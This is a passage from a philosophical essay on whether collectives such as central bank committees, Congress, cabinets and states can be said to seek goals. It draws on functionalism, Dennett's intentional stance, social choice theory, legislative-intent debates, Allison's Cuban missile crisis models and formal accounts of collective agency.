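One answer comes from functionalism, which holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, whether neurons or people play it. Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, explains that on this view a human action inside a group could do the same job for the group as a brain event does for a person. When a committee votes to adopt a target, the vote might do for the committee what forming a desire does for a person, since it steers many later decisions and stays in force until something replaces it. Functionalists then have to find states in the group that play the right roles. They also have to accept that anything else organised in the same way has a mind, however strange it is.

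Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is less demanding. We take this stance towards something when we treat it as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett contrasts this with predicting a thing from its design or its physical make-up. We normally expect an L on the screen when we press the L key because someone designed the computer to do that, but if we have just spilled water on the keyboard, we need to think about the physics. Nobody could predict a chess computer's next move from its physics in any reasonable time, so a decent player assumes that it wants to win. Dennett holds that anything we can usefully predict in this way, over a wide range of behaviour, is *by definition* an intentional system. Deborah Tollefsen has applied the idea to organisations and, as Moen reports, thinks we miss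 "real patterns of social behavior" if we appeal only to the attitudes of individuals.

The problem with this view is that whether a committee has goals seems to depend on who is watching it. An observer clever enough to keep track of every member might have no use for the intentional stance, and it would be strange if the committee lost its goals as a result. Roth reads Dennett as treating talk of beliefs as a mere tool for prediction, and so finds it awkward that List and Pettit rely on Dennett to show that group agents really exist.

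List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, which also discusses corporations, tries to avoid this problem by treating a successful explanation from the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as its definition. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that you can drive, but having one isn't the same as being able to drive. This seems like the right way to use the intentional stance, but List then has to say what the evidence is evidence *of*. For corporations, the realist answer is that they meet the functional conditions for having beliefs and desires, with people playing the role that electronics play in an AI system. So a realist who uses the intentional stance in this way has to accept functionalism as well.

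### The nation of China

The best-known illustration of that unwelcome consequence is Block's example of the people of China doing the work of neurons, which Silver wanted to avoid. In the full version, from the late 1970s, each of a billion people has a two-way radio linking them to one another and to an artificial body. By following a few simple rules about when to send a signal, they control the body together for an hour. If functionalism is true, the nation has a mind for that hour. Block doubted that it would have any mental states, and especially that it would have experiences.

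The doubt is much weaker for goals than for experience. Suppose the artificial body runs short of water, walks to a tap, finds it shut off and goes to look for a river. We may be confident that the system as a whole doesn't feel thirsty, but it is hard to deny that it is trying to get water. Someone who agrees with John Searle that only individual brains can have thoughts may still deny it, but they would have to say that this well-directed behaviour isn't seeking because there is no mind behind it. That repeats the mind version of the category objection, and Block's example gives it no new support.

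The example also differs from a committee in a way that matters for the shorthand view, because the people with radios needn't know what the body is doing, and probably none of them wants it to find water. If the system seeks water, its goal is separate from theirs. Members of the central bank's committee, by contrast, know what they are trying to do. That makes it easier to believe that the committee seeks low inflation, but harder to believe that its goal is anything more than theirs.

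### Do we need the group's attitudes?

List argues for taking group attitudes literally mainly by comparing them to forces in physics. If physicists can't explain how things move without mentioning a certain force, we have good reason to believe the force exists. Likewise, if social scientists can't explain what some collectives do without treating them as agents, we have good reason to believe they are agents, at least until someone finds a problem. In the theory of the firm, for example, economists treat firms as maximising expected profits given their beliefs about the market. Others have used game theory to model the Cold War as a contest between two rational players, the United States and the Soviet Union.

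Roth had already raised doubts about arguments of this kind. No theory in social science is as well established as the best theories in physics, and some rival theories mention only individuals. So a person who finds group minds absurd can reasonably conclude that social scientists don't need them. List only assumes that someone could argue that social scientists do need them, and admits that the Cold War explanations are somewhat simplistic. Economists can also use the theory of the firm without believing that firms have minds, much as engineers treat a bridge's weight as acting at a single point.

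Roth thinks Pettit may have a more practical kind of need in mind. A political party that keeps contradicting itself becomes a laughing stock, so people who want it to succeed *have to* make its policies consistent. Roth asks who is making this practical decision. If it is the party, the argument is circular, because it assumes that a party can have attitudes. So it must be the members, and then we need to look at their reasons. Colleague A, for example, thinks the train is too slow. If A has no good reason to board it, A is being irrational, and an irrational person's point of view is a poor basis for showing that groups must be rational. If A does have a good reason, such as a reward for keeping the group consistent, that reason explains why A boards without any appeal to the group's intention.

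This is a strong argument against Pettit, but the last step is a bit quick. Suppose that A wants to do whatever the three of them decide. To explain why A boards a train instead of getting into a taxi, we have to mention what they decided, and before the vote none of them favoured it. Roth could reply that "what they decided" is only the result of votes and a rule, which anyone on the platform could work out. That seems true, but the decision still guides three people's behaviour without being any one person's opinion. Whether to call it an intention of the group depends on how much we require of intentions.

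### Members are not neurons

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, denies that group agents are fictions of any kind. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, sets out Pettit's reasons before disputing them. Quinton thought that talk of a group's attitudes was a metaphor for its members' attitudes, and Hobbes thought that an assembly speaks with the voice of its majority. Pettit replies that a group can't always take its attitudes from its members in this way, because majorities can contradict themselves. Some theorists of international relations model states as agents purely for convenience, for example to predict whether one country will cut its defence spending if another does. Pettit draws on Dennett to argue against them that a group we can successfully interpret as an agent is not fictional.

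Moen accepts that majorities can contradict themselves but still thinks group agents are fictions. Moen starts from Dennett's principle, which List and Pettit accept, that we should credit a system with no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness than we need to understand its behaviour. Moen then tries to show that we don't need to credit groups with any, once we remember that members know how the rules work.

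In a rough version of Moen's main example, put in terms of interest rates, three committee members agree that they should raise rates if and only if inflation will otherwise stay high and a rise would bring it down.

| | Will inflation stay high? | Would a rise bring it down? | Raise rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | yes | yes | yes |
| Emil | yes | no | no |
| Faye | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

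If the committee votes on the first two questions and draws the conclusion from the results, it raises rates. List and Pettit would see a group correcting its own inconsistency. Moen would ask why Emil voted as he did. Emil opposes a rise, and he could have prevented it by voting no on the first question, since Faye was also voting no. If he voted yes, he must have cared more about the committee's view of inflation than about the interest rate. If Emil had written the agenda, he could have had the committee vote only on the rate.

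On this analysis, what Emil and Faye care about settles the outcome whichever procedure the committee uses:

| | They care most about the reasons | They care most about the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Committee votes on the two premises | rates rise | rates stay the same |
| Committee votes on the rate | rates rise | rates stay the same |

One of these cases requires odd behaviour. When the committee votes on the rate and Emil and Faye care most about the reasons, both vote for a rise they oppose in order to commit the committee to the premise each cares about.

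Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes, every decision procedure without a dictator is open to manipulation by members. List and Franz Dietrich later proved a similar result about judgments. List and Pettit often compare a group's members to a person's neurons. Moen answers that members, unlike neurons, act strategically, so we can't understand a group if we ignore what its members are trying to do.

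However, this analysis can explain either result. If rates rise, we conclude that Emil cared about the forecast, and if they don't, that he cared about the rate. We therefore need independent evidence of what he cared about, such as what he told a colleague. Emil also has to guess how Faye will vote, and on a committee of twelve he would have to guess many more votes.

Moen's earlier article has a stronger example, because in it the intentional stance seems to give the wrong answer. All three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming, but two of them don't want the party to support cuts in emissions. The party decides its policies by voting on the premises, so these two vote that greenhouse gases don't cause warming in order to prevent that support. The party now officially rejects a claim that the evidence plainly supports and every member believes.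 From the intentional stance we would have expected a rational party to accept the claim, and we can understand why it didn't only by looking at the members.

List and Pettit know about this problem. They suggest designing groups so that nobody gains by voting dishonestly, or getting members to care more about the premises than about the conclusion. Moen objects that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that the intentional stance ought to work on groups as they are.

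That is fair, but the party may not be so hard to interpret. Anyone who watches it will notice that it turns down every proposal to cut emissions, and will suspect that it denies the science because it dislikes the policies. If it also moved its headquarters away from the coast, we might doubt that it believed its own resolution. We think about people in the same way. Moen describes one, Linda, who ignores the evidence about warming because she wants to go on consuming as much as she does now. Moen's point is that the party, unlike Linda, contains smaller agents who misreport what they believe. This difference matters for explaining how the party came to deny the science, but much less for working out what the party's goal is, since we can see without knowing how anyone voted that it is trying to avoid cutting emissions.

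List also answers the point about neurons. Suppose an agent took over the work of your cerebellum. You would still be the one who picked up a cup. So a group can't be ruled out as an agent just because its parts are agents. Moen could reply, also correctly, that if your new cerebellum formed its own plans, your doctors would need to know about them.

### Signing for a country

*Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) discusses cases where one person or group's act counts as the act of another. When the president ratifies a treaty with the Senate's consent, we say that the United States has entered into it. When a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, the corporation has filed for bankruptcy. Once we know who did what, and which rules make it count, there seems to be no further act for the country or the corporation to perform.

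Ludwig treats plural sentences similarly, building on Davidson's idea that sentences about actions are about events. "We moved the piano" could mean that each of us moved it at a different time, or that there was a single moving of the piano and we were both agents of it. On the second reading we did something together, but the only agents are you and me. List agrees that people can carry furniture downstairs together without forming a group agent.

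Corporations are a harder case because they outlast the people in them. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig notes that people often take a corporation to have goals and beliefs that don't belong to the "successive waves of people" who fill its posts. Ludwig argues that a post, like a banknote, has its function because people accept that it does, but the holder of a post carries out that function partly by acting intentionally. On this account, when we say that a corporation did something, we are talking about people acting in roles that others recognise.

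Ludwig's approach works very well for treaties and bankruptcies, which happen because somebody does a particular thing on a particular day. Seeking a goal is different, since no single vote or signature counts as the committee's seeking 2 per cent inflation. Perhaps the committee seeks it because the members' posts require them to aim at it, which seems close to the truth about the Federal Reserve. But the Minerals Management Service also had a duty to keep drilling safe, and we can't tell from a list of its officials' duties whether it was trying to. Even if Ludwig's approach works for goals, it explains what makes sentences about collective goals true and gives us no reason to think those sentences are false.

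### A pattern that members produce

Nobody in this debate thinks a committee can change an interest rate without its members. List accepts that what a group does depends on what its members contribute. The group's behaviour can still follow a real pattern. A thermostat's parts wholly produce its behaviour, and it still brings the room back to 20 degrees when someone opens a window.

Moen nearly agrees, allowing that a group's actions can fit a pattern reliably enough, over time and in different situations, for the group to make commitments. But Moen denies that this makes the group a real agent. Plasticity and persistence are features of just this kind of pattern, so if a high degree of both is enough for seeking a goal, the committee can seek low inflation even if Moen is right about everything else.

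We can also learn something from the pattern that we wouldn't learn by looking at the members one at a time. On List's account of control, a state makes the difference to an action if the action wouldn't have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in similar circumstances. In September 2026, the Federal Reserve's committee voted unanimously to raise rates. No single vote made the difference, because the committee would have raised rates even if that member had voted no. The target did make a difference, because inflation was about 3.6 per cent, and with a target of 4 the committee would have had little reason to raise rates. With a target of 2, it would presumably have raised them even if a few members had been different people.

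The shorthand view can answer that most of the members wanted 2 per cent inflation, and that their wanting it made the difference. This is a good answer for the Federal Reserve, whose members unanimously reaffirmed the target, so the committee's goal may be nothing more than a goal they share. It is less good for the imaginary committee whose members were split between 1 and 3 per cent and settled on 2. Someone who knew all their private wishes but hadn't heard about the compromise would probably predict the wrong interest rate.

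A committee can also seek a goal without being a group agent by List and Pettit's standards. As Moen explains, if a group strictly follows its majority, its attitudes reduce to those of the majority's members, and it isn't an agent in its own right. A committee that sets each interest rate by majority vote might fail that test and still push inflation towards 2 per cent year after year. So someone can believe that a central bank has a goal while thinking that List and Pettit are wrong about group minds, or that very few groups have them.

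A committee that followed Taylor's rule mechanically would still be seeking 2 per cent inflation in the thin sense, though it might have no more free will than a thermostat. List's paper on free will points out that we can describe a chess computer either as choosing the best move or as going from each position to the next by a fixed rule. Where the second description works just as well, List thinks we shouldn't credit the system with free will, but that is a separate question from whether it seeks a goal. Taylor's rule looks like a description of the second kind for a central bank, since it gives an interest rate for every combination of inflation and output without referring to what the bank wants. But the inflation target is one of the numbers in the rule. List mentions a possible argument that if we need the computer's objective in order to state its rule, we haven't got rid of the objective,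 and the same would apply to the bank.

The shorthand view is most plausible when one person is in control. Roth compares a group whose leader controls it completely to a puppet. We don't need to suppose that a puppet has a mind, however cleverly it behaves, because the puppeteer's mind explains everything it does. If the Federal Reserve's target had changed on the day Warsh took over from Powell, we would have had good reason to say that the old goal had been Powell's.

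## Which governments, and which parts of them, qualify?

In Britain, "the government" usually means the prime minister and the other ministers. In the United States, it can mean the president's administration alone, or the administration together with Congress, the courts and the agencies. The claim that the American government was trying to raise tariffs in 2025 is clearly true of the administration. It is much less clearly true of the government as a whole, since Congress had not enacted those tariffs and the Supreme Court ruled that the president couldn't impose them under a 1977 law.

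A central bank's committee is a fairly easy case because it is small and has one main job. Most parts of a government are larger or have many jobs.

### Is Congress a "they"?

In "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle attacked the idea of *legislative intent*, the meaning or purpose that a legislature supposedly had in mind when it passed a law. *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?* (Doerfler 2017) sets out Shepsle's reasoning.

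Part of the argument relies on voting cycles, in which an outsider can't tell the will of the majority from the agenda-setter's manoeuvres.

The rest would apply even if cycles never happened. When a bill passes, we learn that a majority in each chamber preferred it to leaving the law alone, but we don't learn why. One member might vote for a health bill because she expects it to work, and another because he expects it to do very little except make him look concerned. Shepsle concluded that legislators have many intents but the legislature has no single one. The legal scholar Max Radin had made a similar complaint in 1930, writing that several hundred legislators would almost never have the same particular cases in mind. If they ban dangerous weapons from trains, for example, hardly any of them will have considered whether knitting needles count.

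People have answered the argument from cycles in several ways. In *What is New in the New Statutory Interpretation?*, McCubbins and Rodriguez describe work by Arthur Lupia and McCubbins, who think legal scholars greatly overstate what the theorems about voting show. The linguist Timothy Grinsell points out that an individual's judgments can also cycle when they rest on several criteria at once, and we still say that individuals intend things.

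Mixed motives don't rule out a shared intention either. Solan (2005), in *Private Language, Public Laws*, imagines a couple planning a holiday in Virginia. Mario is going for the mountains and Adela for the antique shops, but they both intend to go to Virginia. In the same way, members of Congress can share an intention to pass a health bill while hoping for different things from it. So Shepsle's point casts doubt on whether Congress had a *further* purpose in passing the bill, such as making people healthier, but not on whether it intended to pass it.

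### Who decides what a law means?

Doerfler agrees with Shepsle that Congress has hardly any intentions beyond enacting the words it votes on, but thinks Shepsle gave the wrong reason, because adding up individual attitudes doesn't show what a group intends. People can have matching intentions without forming a group intention, as the two separate trips to the Taj Mahal showed. A group can also intend something that most of its members don't. If a company's chief lawyer decides to settle a lawsuit, we can truly say that the company intends to settle, even if most of its employees have never heard of the suit.

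We can say this because the company's members share an intention to leave legal strategy to the lawyer. On Doerfler's view, Congress lacks this kind of delegation. Its members don't agree to treat anyone's understanding of a bill as Congress's understanding.

Solan thinks they do, and that a court with an unclear law should look at what the responsible committee wrote. Solan compares the court's position to another version of the holiday, in which Adela makes all the plans and Mario tags along, as he does every year. They lose the directions on the way, and neither of them can remember the name of the town, so Adela asks at a petrol station for a small town with a lot of antique shops. Antiques weren't in the directions, but Mario has no reason to object, because the details of *their* plan can only come from the person who worked them out. Congress has used committees from its earliest years,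 and the House of Representatives had ten permanent ones by 1810.

Solan also cites experiments on how people explain group behaviour. When a group appears to discuss things and act together, like the teachers in a university department, people tend to explain its behaviour by its reasons, as they would for one person. They do this less for a scattered group, such as all the heads of department in the country. This explains why people talk so easily about legislative intent, though they could still be mistaken.

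Doerfler's best evidence is how members of Congress behave. They let colleagues and staff draft bills for them, but they regularly and openly reject the committee's interpretation of a bill they are about to pass. If Mario kept telling his friends that he and Adela were going to Florida, we would doubt that he had left the planning to her. Congressional staff have also told researchers that committee reports sometimes include "something we couldn't get in the statute", to please people with a stake in the bill. If other members amend the bill after it leaves the committee, it is also unclear whose intentions count. Doerfler compares this to a film studio that hires a second writer to change the ending of a screenplay. The new ending changes how the audience understands the early scenes, even though the second writer never touched them.

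Solan has one piece of evidence on the other side. The legal scholar William Eskridge found that Congress is much more likely to overturn a court ruling based on a law's plain wording than one based on its legislative history, such as committee reports and debates. Solan takes this as a sign that members accept what the committees say. But committees strongly influence which bills reach a vote, so the finding may only show that committees are happy when judges follow their reports.

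Doerfler's argument seems stronger, but Congress can have some intentions besides passing the text. It has adopted rules about what its words mean, such as a general rule that "person" includes companies. Both chambers also forbid the committees that reconcile their bills from changing wording the chambers have already agreed on. So if such a committee rephrases an agreed passage, we can infer that Congress meant the new wording to say much the same as the old. Congress also states its aims in some laws, such as the Animal Welfare Act, which begins by saying that research animals should receive humane care.

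### Treating Congress as one author

Courts need to refer to what Congress intended. A law on war powers requires the president to withdraw forces from hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war in 1941, but nobody thinks this allows a president to fight wherever he likes today. We know the law means a declaration about the present conflict because we can see that its purpose is to stop presidents from fighting without Congress's approval.

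Doerfler therefore recommends a fiction. Judges should read a law as if one ordinary author had written it, and ask what that author would have meant. Children playing cops and robbers can correctly say that Mary has a gun if she is holding a twig, but not if her hands are empty. Similarly, "had Congress intended" in the tariff case can describe the 1977 law well or badly, even if Congress literally intended nothing on the subject. This is the figure-of-speech reading applied only to legislatures. Doerfler accepts that companies literally have intentions.

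Manning (2015) observes that doubts like these are widespread. They underlie both textualism (the view that judges should go by what a law's words would mean to a reasonable reader) and most of its rivals. In *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*, Victoria Nourse dismisses much of this as "cheap intent skepticism". She argues that groups like Congress obviously make decisions, and that looking for their intent means interpreting those decisions in the context in which they were made, without imagining a mind behind them. In practice, her approach may differ little from Doerfler's fiction.

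Another proposal, from *Legislation, Planning and Deliberation*, is that the *current* legislature has the intention behind an existing law, even after the legislators who passed it have left. That intention gives the legislature reasons to act in certain ways, much as my intention to go running gives me a reason to get up early, but the legislature can still change course. In the tariff case, we would then no longer have to attribute an intention to the Congress of 1977. But today's Congress may have left a law in place only because repealing it would take the agreement of both chambers and usually the president, and it is a bit of a stretch to call that intending.

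Part of a legislature can still seek a goal in the thinner sense. Between 2011 and 2016, the House of Representatives voted dozens of times to repeal or weaken the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 law on health insurance. When one bill failed, the House tried another, which looks like persistence. Congress as a whole wasn't seeking repeal for most of that time, because the Senate blocked the bills. On the shorthand view, the goal belonged to the Republican majority, and for the House this is probably right, since the votes stopped when the majority changed.

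### Three accounts of a crisis

Executives usually have the kind of delegation that Congress lacks. If a cabinet sends its foreign minister to agree to a ceasefire, the other ministers can't normally claim later that they understood the terms differently.

But in some executives, no single person or group can commit the state. Hagan, Everts and colleagues, in *Foreign Policy by Coalition*, distinguish three arrangements. In the first two, a dominant leader or a single group has the final say. Such a group could be a cabinet, a military junta or the politburo of a ruling party, according to Hermann, Stein and colleagues in *Resolve, Accept, or Avoid*. In the third, several independent actors share power and none can commit the state alone, so foreign policy depends on whether they are willing and able to agree.

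Even an executive with a clear leader may be less unified than it looks from outside. The standard example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when an American spy plane photographed the Soviet Union building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union took the missiles away. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison explained these events with three different models:

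| Model | What the government is like | What it helps to explain |
|---|---|---|
| I. Rational actor | One person choosing the best available option | Why a blockade made sense |
| II. Organisational process | A set of organisations following their routines | Why the missile sites were so easy to spot |
| III. Governmental politics | Officials bargaining with one another | Why Kennedy moved from an air strike to a blockade |

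On Model I, the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles, and putting shorter-range ones in Cuba was a quick and cheap way to catch up. The United States chose the blockade because it was stronger than a protest and safer than an attack, and it left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

But this doesn't explain why the Soviet Union shipped the missiles in great secrecy and then built the sites in plain view. Model II does. The organisation that handled the shipping had routines for keeping it secret. The crews who built the sites laid them out as they did at home, where they didn't usually camouflage them.

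Neither of these models does much to explain how the Americans settled on the blockade, since Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike. On Model III, the result depended on who was in the room and whom the president trusted. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, helped build support for the blockade.

In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) admire Allison's book but find its models unclear. Model I seems to assume that the government knows everything relevant, but a rational government can be unsure what its opponent will do, and a good version of the model would allow for this. Models II and III overlap because the people in both seem to have conflicting goals and limited ability to think things through.

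Their most useful suggestion is to separate conflicting goals from poor coordination. People who want the same thing can still fail to achieve it together, because each sees only part of the situation and somebody has to decide who tells whom what. Suppose every Soviet official wanted the sites hidden, but nobody thought to tell the building crews. Then the Soviet government was seeking secrecy and did it badly. The photographs would look the same if the crews' commanders had known that the sites ought to be hidden but cared more about finishing on time, but then it would be harder to say what the government as a whole was seeking.

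Bargaining of the kind described in Model III doesn't rule out a shared goal either. Kennedy's advisers argued about how to get the missiles out of Cuba, but most of them came to agree that the missiles had to go. The administration also prepared an air strike in case the blockade failed. The American side of the crisis is therefore quite a good example of an executive seeking a goal, even though Allison's book is famous for undermining the idea that governments act like one person.

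### When do departments add up to one agent?

Christopher Achen took up a more precise version of this question in a 1989 conference paper on when a state with bureaucratic politics is "representable as a unitary rational actor". A small example shows one way in which this can happen. Suppose that the diplomats and the generals in a crisis value three options like this:

| | Talks | Blockade | Air strike |
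|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomats | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Generals | 0 | 6 | 10 |

If the government gives both departments equal weight and picks the option with the highest average, it chooses the blockade, which scores 6 against 5 for each of the others. If the generals have 70 per cent of the weight, the air strike wins with 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, while the blockade still scores 6 and talks score 3. In either case the weighted average is itself a utility function, so an outsider can treat the government as one rational agent as long as the weights stay fixed, even though the departments disagree about almost everything.

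But the weights may depend on the question. Suppose the generals have 70 per cent of the weight when both options are military, so the air strike beats the blockade by 7 to 6. The departments have equal weight when the choice is between the blockade and talks, so the blockade wins by 6 to 5. The diplomats have 70 per cent of the weight when the choice is between talks and an air strike, perhaps because the president worries about what allies will say, so talks win by 7 to 3. The government then prefers the strike to the blockade, the blockade to talks, and talks to the strike, although neither department has changed its mind.

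Fixed weights are a demanding requirement. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly ignored how an organisation's utility function depends on those of its members. The few who address the question assume that it is an average, but it is unclear what real procedure, if any, would produce one. A president who weighs the views of both departments might come close, but the weights would be the president's own, so the goal might seem to be the president's as well.

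The choice between studying the whole and studying its parts also arises within a single agency. Brehm and Gates (2015), in *Bureaucratic Politics Arising from, Not Defined by, a Principal-Agency Dyad*, prefer to study the individuals because this makes the causal steps clear. They grant that treating an agency as a unit can tell us a lot about its overall performance, though it hides internal conflicts. Knowing that a tax office is trying to reduce evasion is probably enough to predict whether it will collect more next year, but we may need to know whether the local inspector is a customer at a particular restaurant to predict whether the office will inspect it.

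### Is the state a person?

International relations scholars talk about states as actors all the time, but most, when pressed, say this is only a useful fiction. Wendt (2004), in *The state as person in international theory*, argues that it is literally true in one respect, because states have intentions, meaning that they pursue purposes. For Wendt, a person in the full sense must also be an organism and be conscious. Wendt argues that if everything is ultimately physical, states can't be conscious, and at most they are superorganisms, like beehives.

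Wendt starts from the success of theories that treat states as actors. Physicists believe in atoms, which they can't see directly, partly because it would be a miracle if theories about atoms worked so well and there were no atoms. Similarly, if states didn't have purposes, it would be surprising that assuming they do helps so much in explaining world politics. Wendt adds that if the state as actor were a fiction, we might expect scholars to have replaced it with something more accurate by now.

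This argument isn't very strong on its own. Astronomers predicted the positions of the planets quite well for over a thousand years using a theory in which the sun goes round the earth. Theories about states are also much less successful than theories about atoms. And even if their success needs an explanation, the explanation could lie in something smaller than the state. If a few leaders decide most of a country's foreign policy, a theory about "the Soviet Union" may work because it is roughly true of them.

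Wendt therefore also argues directly against reducing a state's intentions to those of its members. Some of these arguments are familiar, such as that groups can intend things no member intends and can outlast all their members. Others concern large groups in particular. One is that nobody can intend to do what they can't control, and no individual can impose sanctions or wage a war alone. Wendt also suggests that the American decision to invade Iraq didn't depend much on exactly which Americans supported it.

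The point about control is the weakest of these. Nobody can play a string quartet alone, but each player can intend that the four of them play it, and we don't need a fifth intention belonging to the quartet. The point about Iraq is better, but it depends on who is in the group, because replacing the president might have made a difference even though replacing a thousand ordinary supporters of the war would not have.

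*Supervenience* offers one way to reject reduction without believing in a group mind that exists independently of its members. A state's intentions supervene on its members' intentions if the state's intentions cannot differ unless the members' intentions do. Different combinations of members could still produce the same policy. However, the three colleagues in Chicago could hold the same opinions about the train and reach different decisions under different voting rules, so supervenience holds only if the members' intentions include their acceptance of a particular voting rule.

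Wendt's account also suggests which states qualify. A group has *corporate* intentions if it has a central authority that can make decisions binding on its members. Most states and multinational companies have such an authority. Wendt describes the European Union as a mixed case because it has many institutions but too little central control. Recognition by other countries is a separate matter. Wendt's examples, from 2004, are Taiwan, which controlled its territory although many states didn't recognise it, and Somalia, which other states recognised although no government controlled it. By the central-authority standard, Taiwan could pursue goals but Somalia could not. Recognition can even go to things that are unaware of it, as when courts in medieval Europe tried animals for crimes and the animals remained unable to understand the charges.

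Peter Lomas replies in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) that Wendt offers a choice between two false extremes: reducing states to individuals or calling them persons on a very thin definition of personhood. Lomas objects that this definition leaves out moral standards and misrepresents the full nature of human beings. He also doubts that any state is ever the perfect corporate agent Wendt describes, and thinks "it would be suspect if it were".

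Wendt's original article partly answers the complaint about morality. It distinguishes psychological persons, who have certain mental abilities, from legal persons, who have rights and duties, and moral persons, who are accountable for what they do. Wendt claims only that states are psychological persons, and warns that people have used claims on behalf of the state to justify fascism and genocide. A thin definition is useful for asking whether states can seek goals, because it leaves out things that goal seeking may not require.

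Lomas is right that no state is perfectly unified, but a state doesn't have to be to seek a goal, any more than a person does. The worry about a perfectly unified state seems sound, because a country in which every ministry, court and newspaper worked towards the same end would probably have imprisoned the people who disagreed.

### Comparing the bodies

These bodies differ mainly in who can commit them, what happens when their members disagree, and what remains when those members leave.

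| Body | Who can bind the whole? | How does it settle conflicts? | Do its goals survive new personnel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A majority, but usually only to a text | Votes, amendments and deals | Laws stay in force, but the aims behind them may not |
| Cabinet | Its leader or the ministers together, and in some coalitions nobody | Discussion, the leader's decision or resignations | Often not, especially after an election |
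| Agency | Its head or board, within the law | Orders, rules and sometimes votes | Often, because the staff, rules and legal duties remain |
| Whole state | Different people for different matters | Its constitution, courts and elections | Some do, such as repaying debts, and others change with each administration |

A government agency is usually the best candidate for having lasting goals of its own. Its head can make commitments on its behalf, as a company's chief lawyer can commit the company to a settlement, and its work continues when the head leaves. A cabinet may pursue its goals just as hard, but they are easier to explain as the goals of its leader or the ruling party, and they often end when that leader or party leaves office.

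Whether a government as a whole seeks a goal also depends on how these bodies work together. A British prime minister with a reliable majority can usually get a bill through Parliament, so the rest of the state soon works towards the cabinet's goal. An American president may face a hostile Congress for years. If the president seeks lower emissions and Congress refuses to pay for the effort, the United States as a whole may be seeking neither lower nor higher emissions.

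The whole state is a better candidate for a goal seeker in some areas than in others. In many countries, one person or a small group can give orders to all the armed forces, and the political parties agree that the country should not lose wars. Where towns run the schools, each town can pursue a different idea of a good education, and there may be nobody with the authority to choose between them. So "the state wants security", which looked like the hardest of the ordinary sentences to defend, may be easier than "the state wants better schools", at least if "wants" means no more than "seeks".

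## How can one test whether a collective is seeking a goal?

We can easily invent a goal that fits everything a government has done. The Federal Reserve's committee raised interest rates in September 2026 and held them in October, so we could say its goal was to do exactly that. A utility function can express this goal by assigning 1 to that pair of decisions and 0 to every other pair. If the committee had decided differently, we could have assigned the 1 to those decisions instead.

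The committee always maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, because nothing else it could have done would have scored higher. The coherence theorems don't exclude this function, since a chooser who is indifferent between all outcomes meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that someone who models a thing this way makes no false predictions only because they make no predictions at all.

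A useful test needs predictions that could turn out wrong, preferably about what happens when conditions change. Suppose one economist thinks the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee seeks 2 per cent inflation, and another thinks it just copies the European Central Bank. If American inflation and European interest rates have risen and fallen together for years, both economists can explain every past decision. But they disagree about what the committee will do if European rates fall while American inflation is stuck at 4 per cent. One can test claims about plasticity and persistence in the same way.

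### Two coins

Another way to exclude the constant function is to require that the agent's choice be better than every alternative. This idea appears in a discussion of Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency*, a post calling for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, such as states composed of citizens. Kulveit compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when insights were scattered across military manuals, books on gambling and board games.

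Kulveit wants the theory to use the same kind of mathematical object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract wouldn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. The theory should also represent goals and beliefs, and describe conflicts between levels, including cases where the larger agent gains power at the expense of the smaller ones.

A review printed under the post offers a toy model, which the reviewer calls "extremely simplistic". In this model, we can say that a chooser intended its choice if that choice is better than every alternative under some utility function and some belief about how the world depends on what it chooses.

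In the reviewer's example, two players can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin, and both flip. Call them Greta and Hugo. We can explain Greta's flip by supposing that she wants the two results to match and believes that Hugo will somehow anticipate any definite choice and do the opposite:

| Greta's choice | What she expects of Hugo | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Tails | 0 |
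| Tails | Heads | 0 |
| Flip | Flip | 1/2 |

Flipping is Greta's single best choice, so we can say she intended it. We can explain Hugo's flip in the same way, for example by supposing he wants the results to differ and expects Greta to copy him.

We can now treat the pair as one chooser. Nothing in the example lies outside the pair, so strange beliefs can't explain its choice, and only its utility function can vary. Suppose it values two heads at 8, heads then tails at 4, tails then heads at 3, and two tails at 1. If both players flip, each result has a 1 in 4 chance, so the expected utility is (8 + 4 + 3 + 1)/4 = 4. Choosing heads twice would give 8. No other utilities would make flipping the only best choice, because an average can't be higher than the highest number in it. If all four utilities are equal, flipping only ties with the other choices. So the pair can't have intended to flip,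 even though each player could have.

The three colleagues in Chicago showed that a group can decide on something none of its members favours. Greta and Hugo show that a group can also lack a purpose even when each of its members has one.

However, in other cases the model attributes intentions far too easily. If both players choose heads, we can assign a value of 1 to two heads and 0 to every other outcome, and the pair then counts as having intended two heads, even if the players live in different cities and have never heard of each other. It is hard to tell whether two people are acting as one when each has made only a single decision.

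### Changing the game

Jørgensen and colleagues define an agent by how it responds to changed conditions. They describe a situation as a *causal game*, roughly a diagram of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each player cares about. In their version, every part of the diagram has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines what happens there. The mechanism behind a decision is the decider's policy. Something is an agent with a certain utility function if, whatever the other mechanisms are, it adopts a policy that a rational chooser with that function might adopt. They usually take "rational" to mean doing as well as possible given what everyone else is doing, which game theorists call a *best response*.

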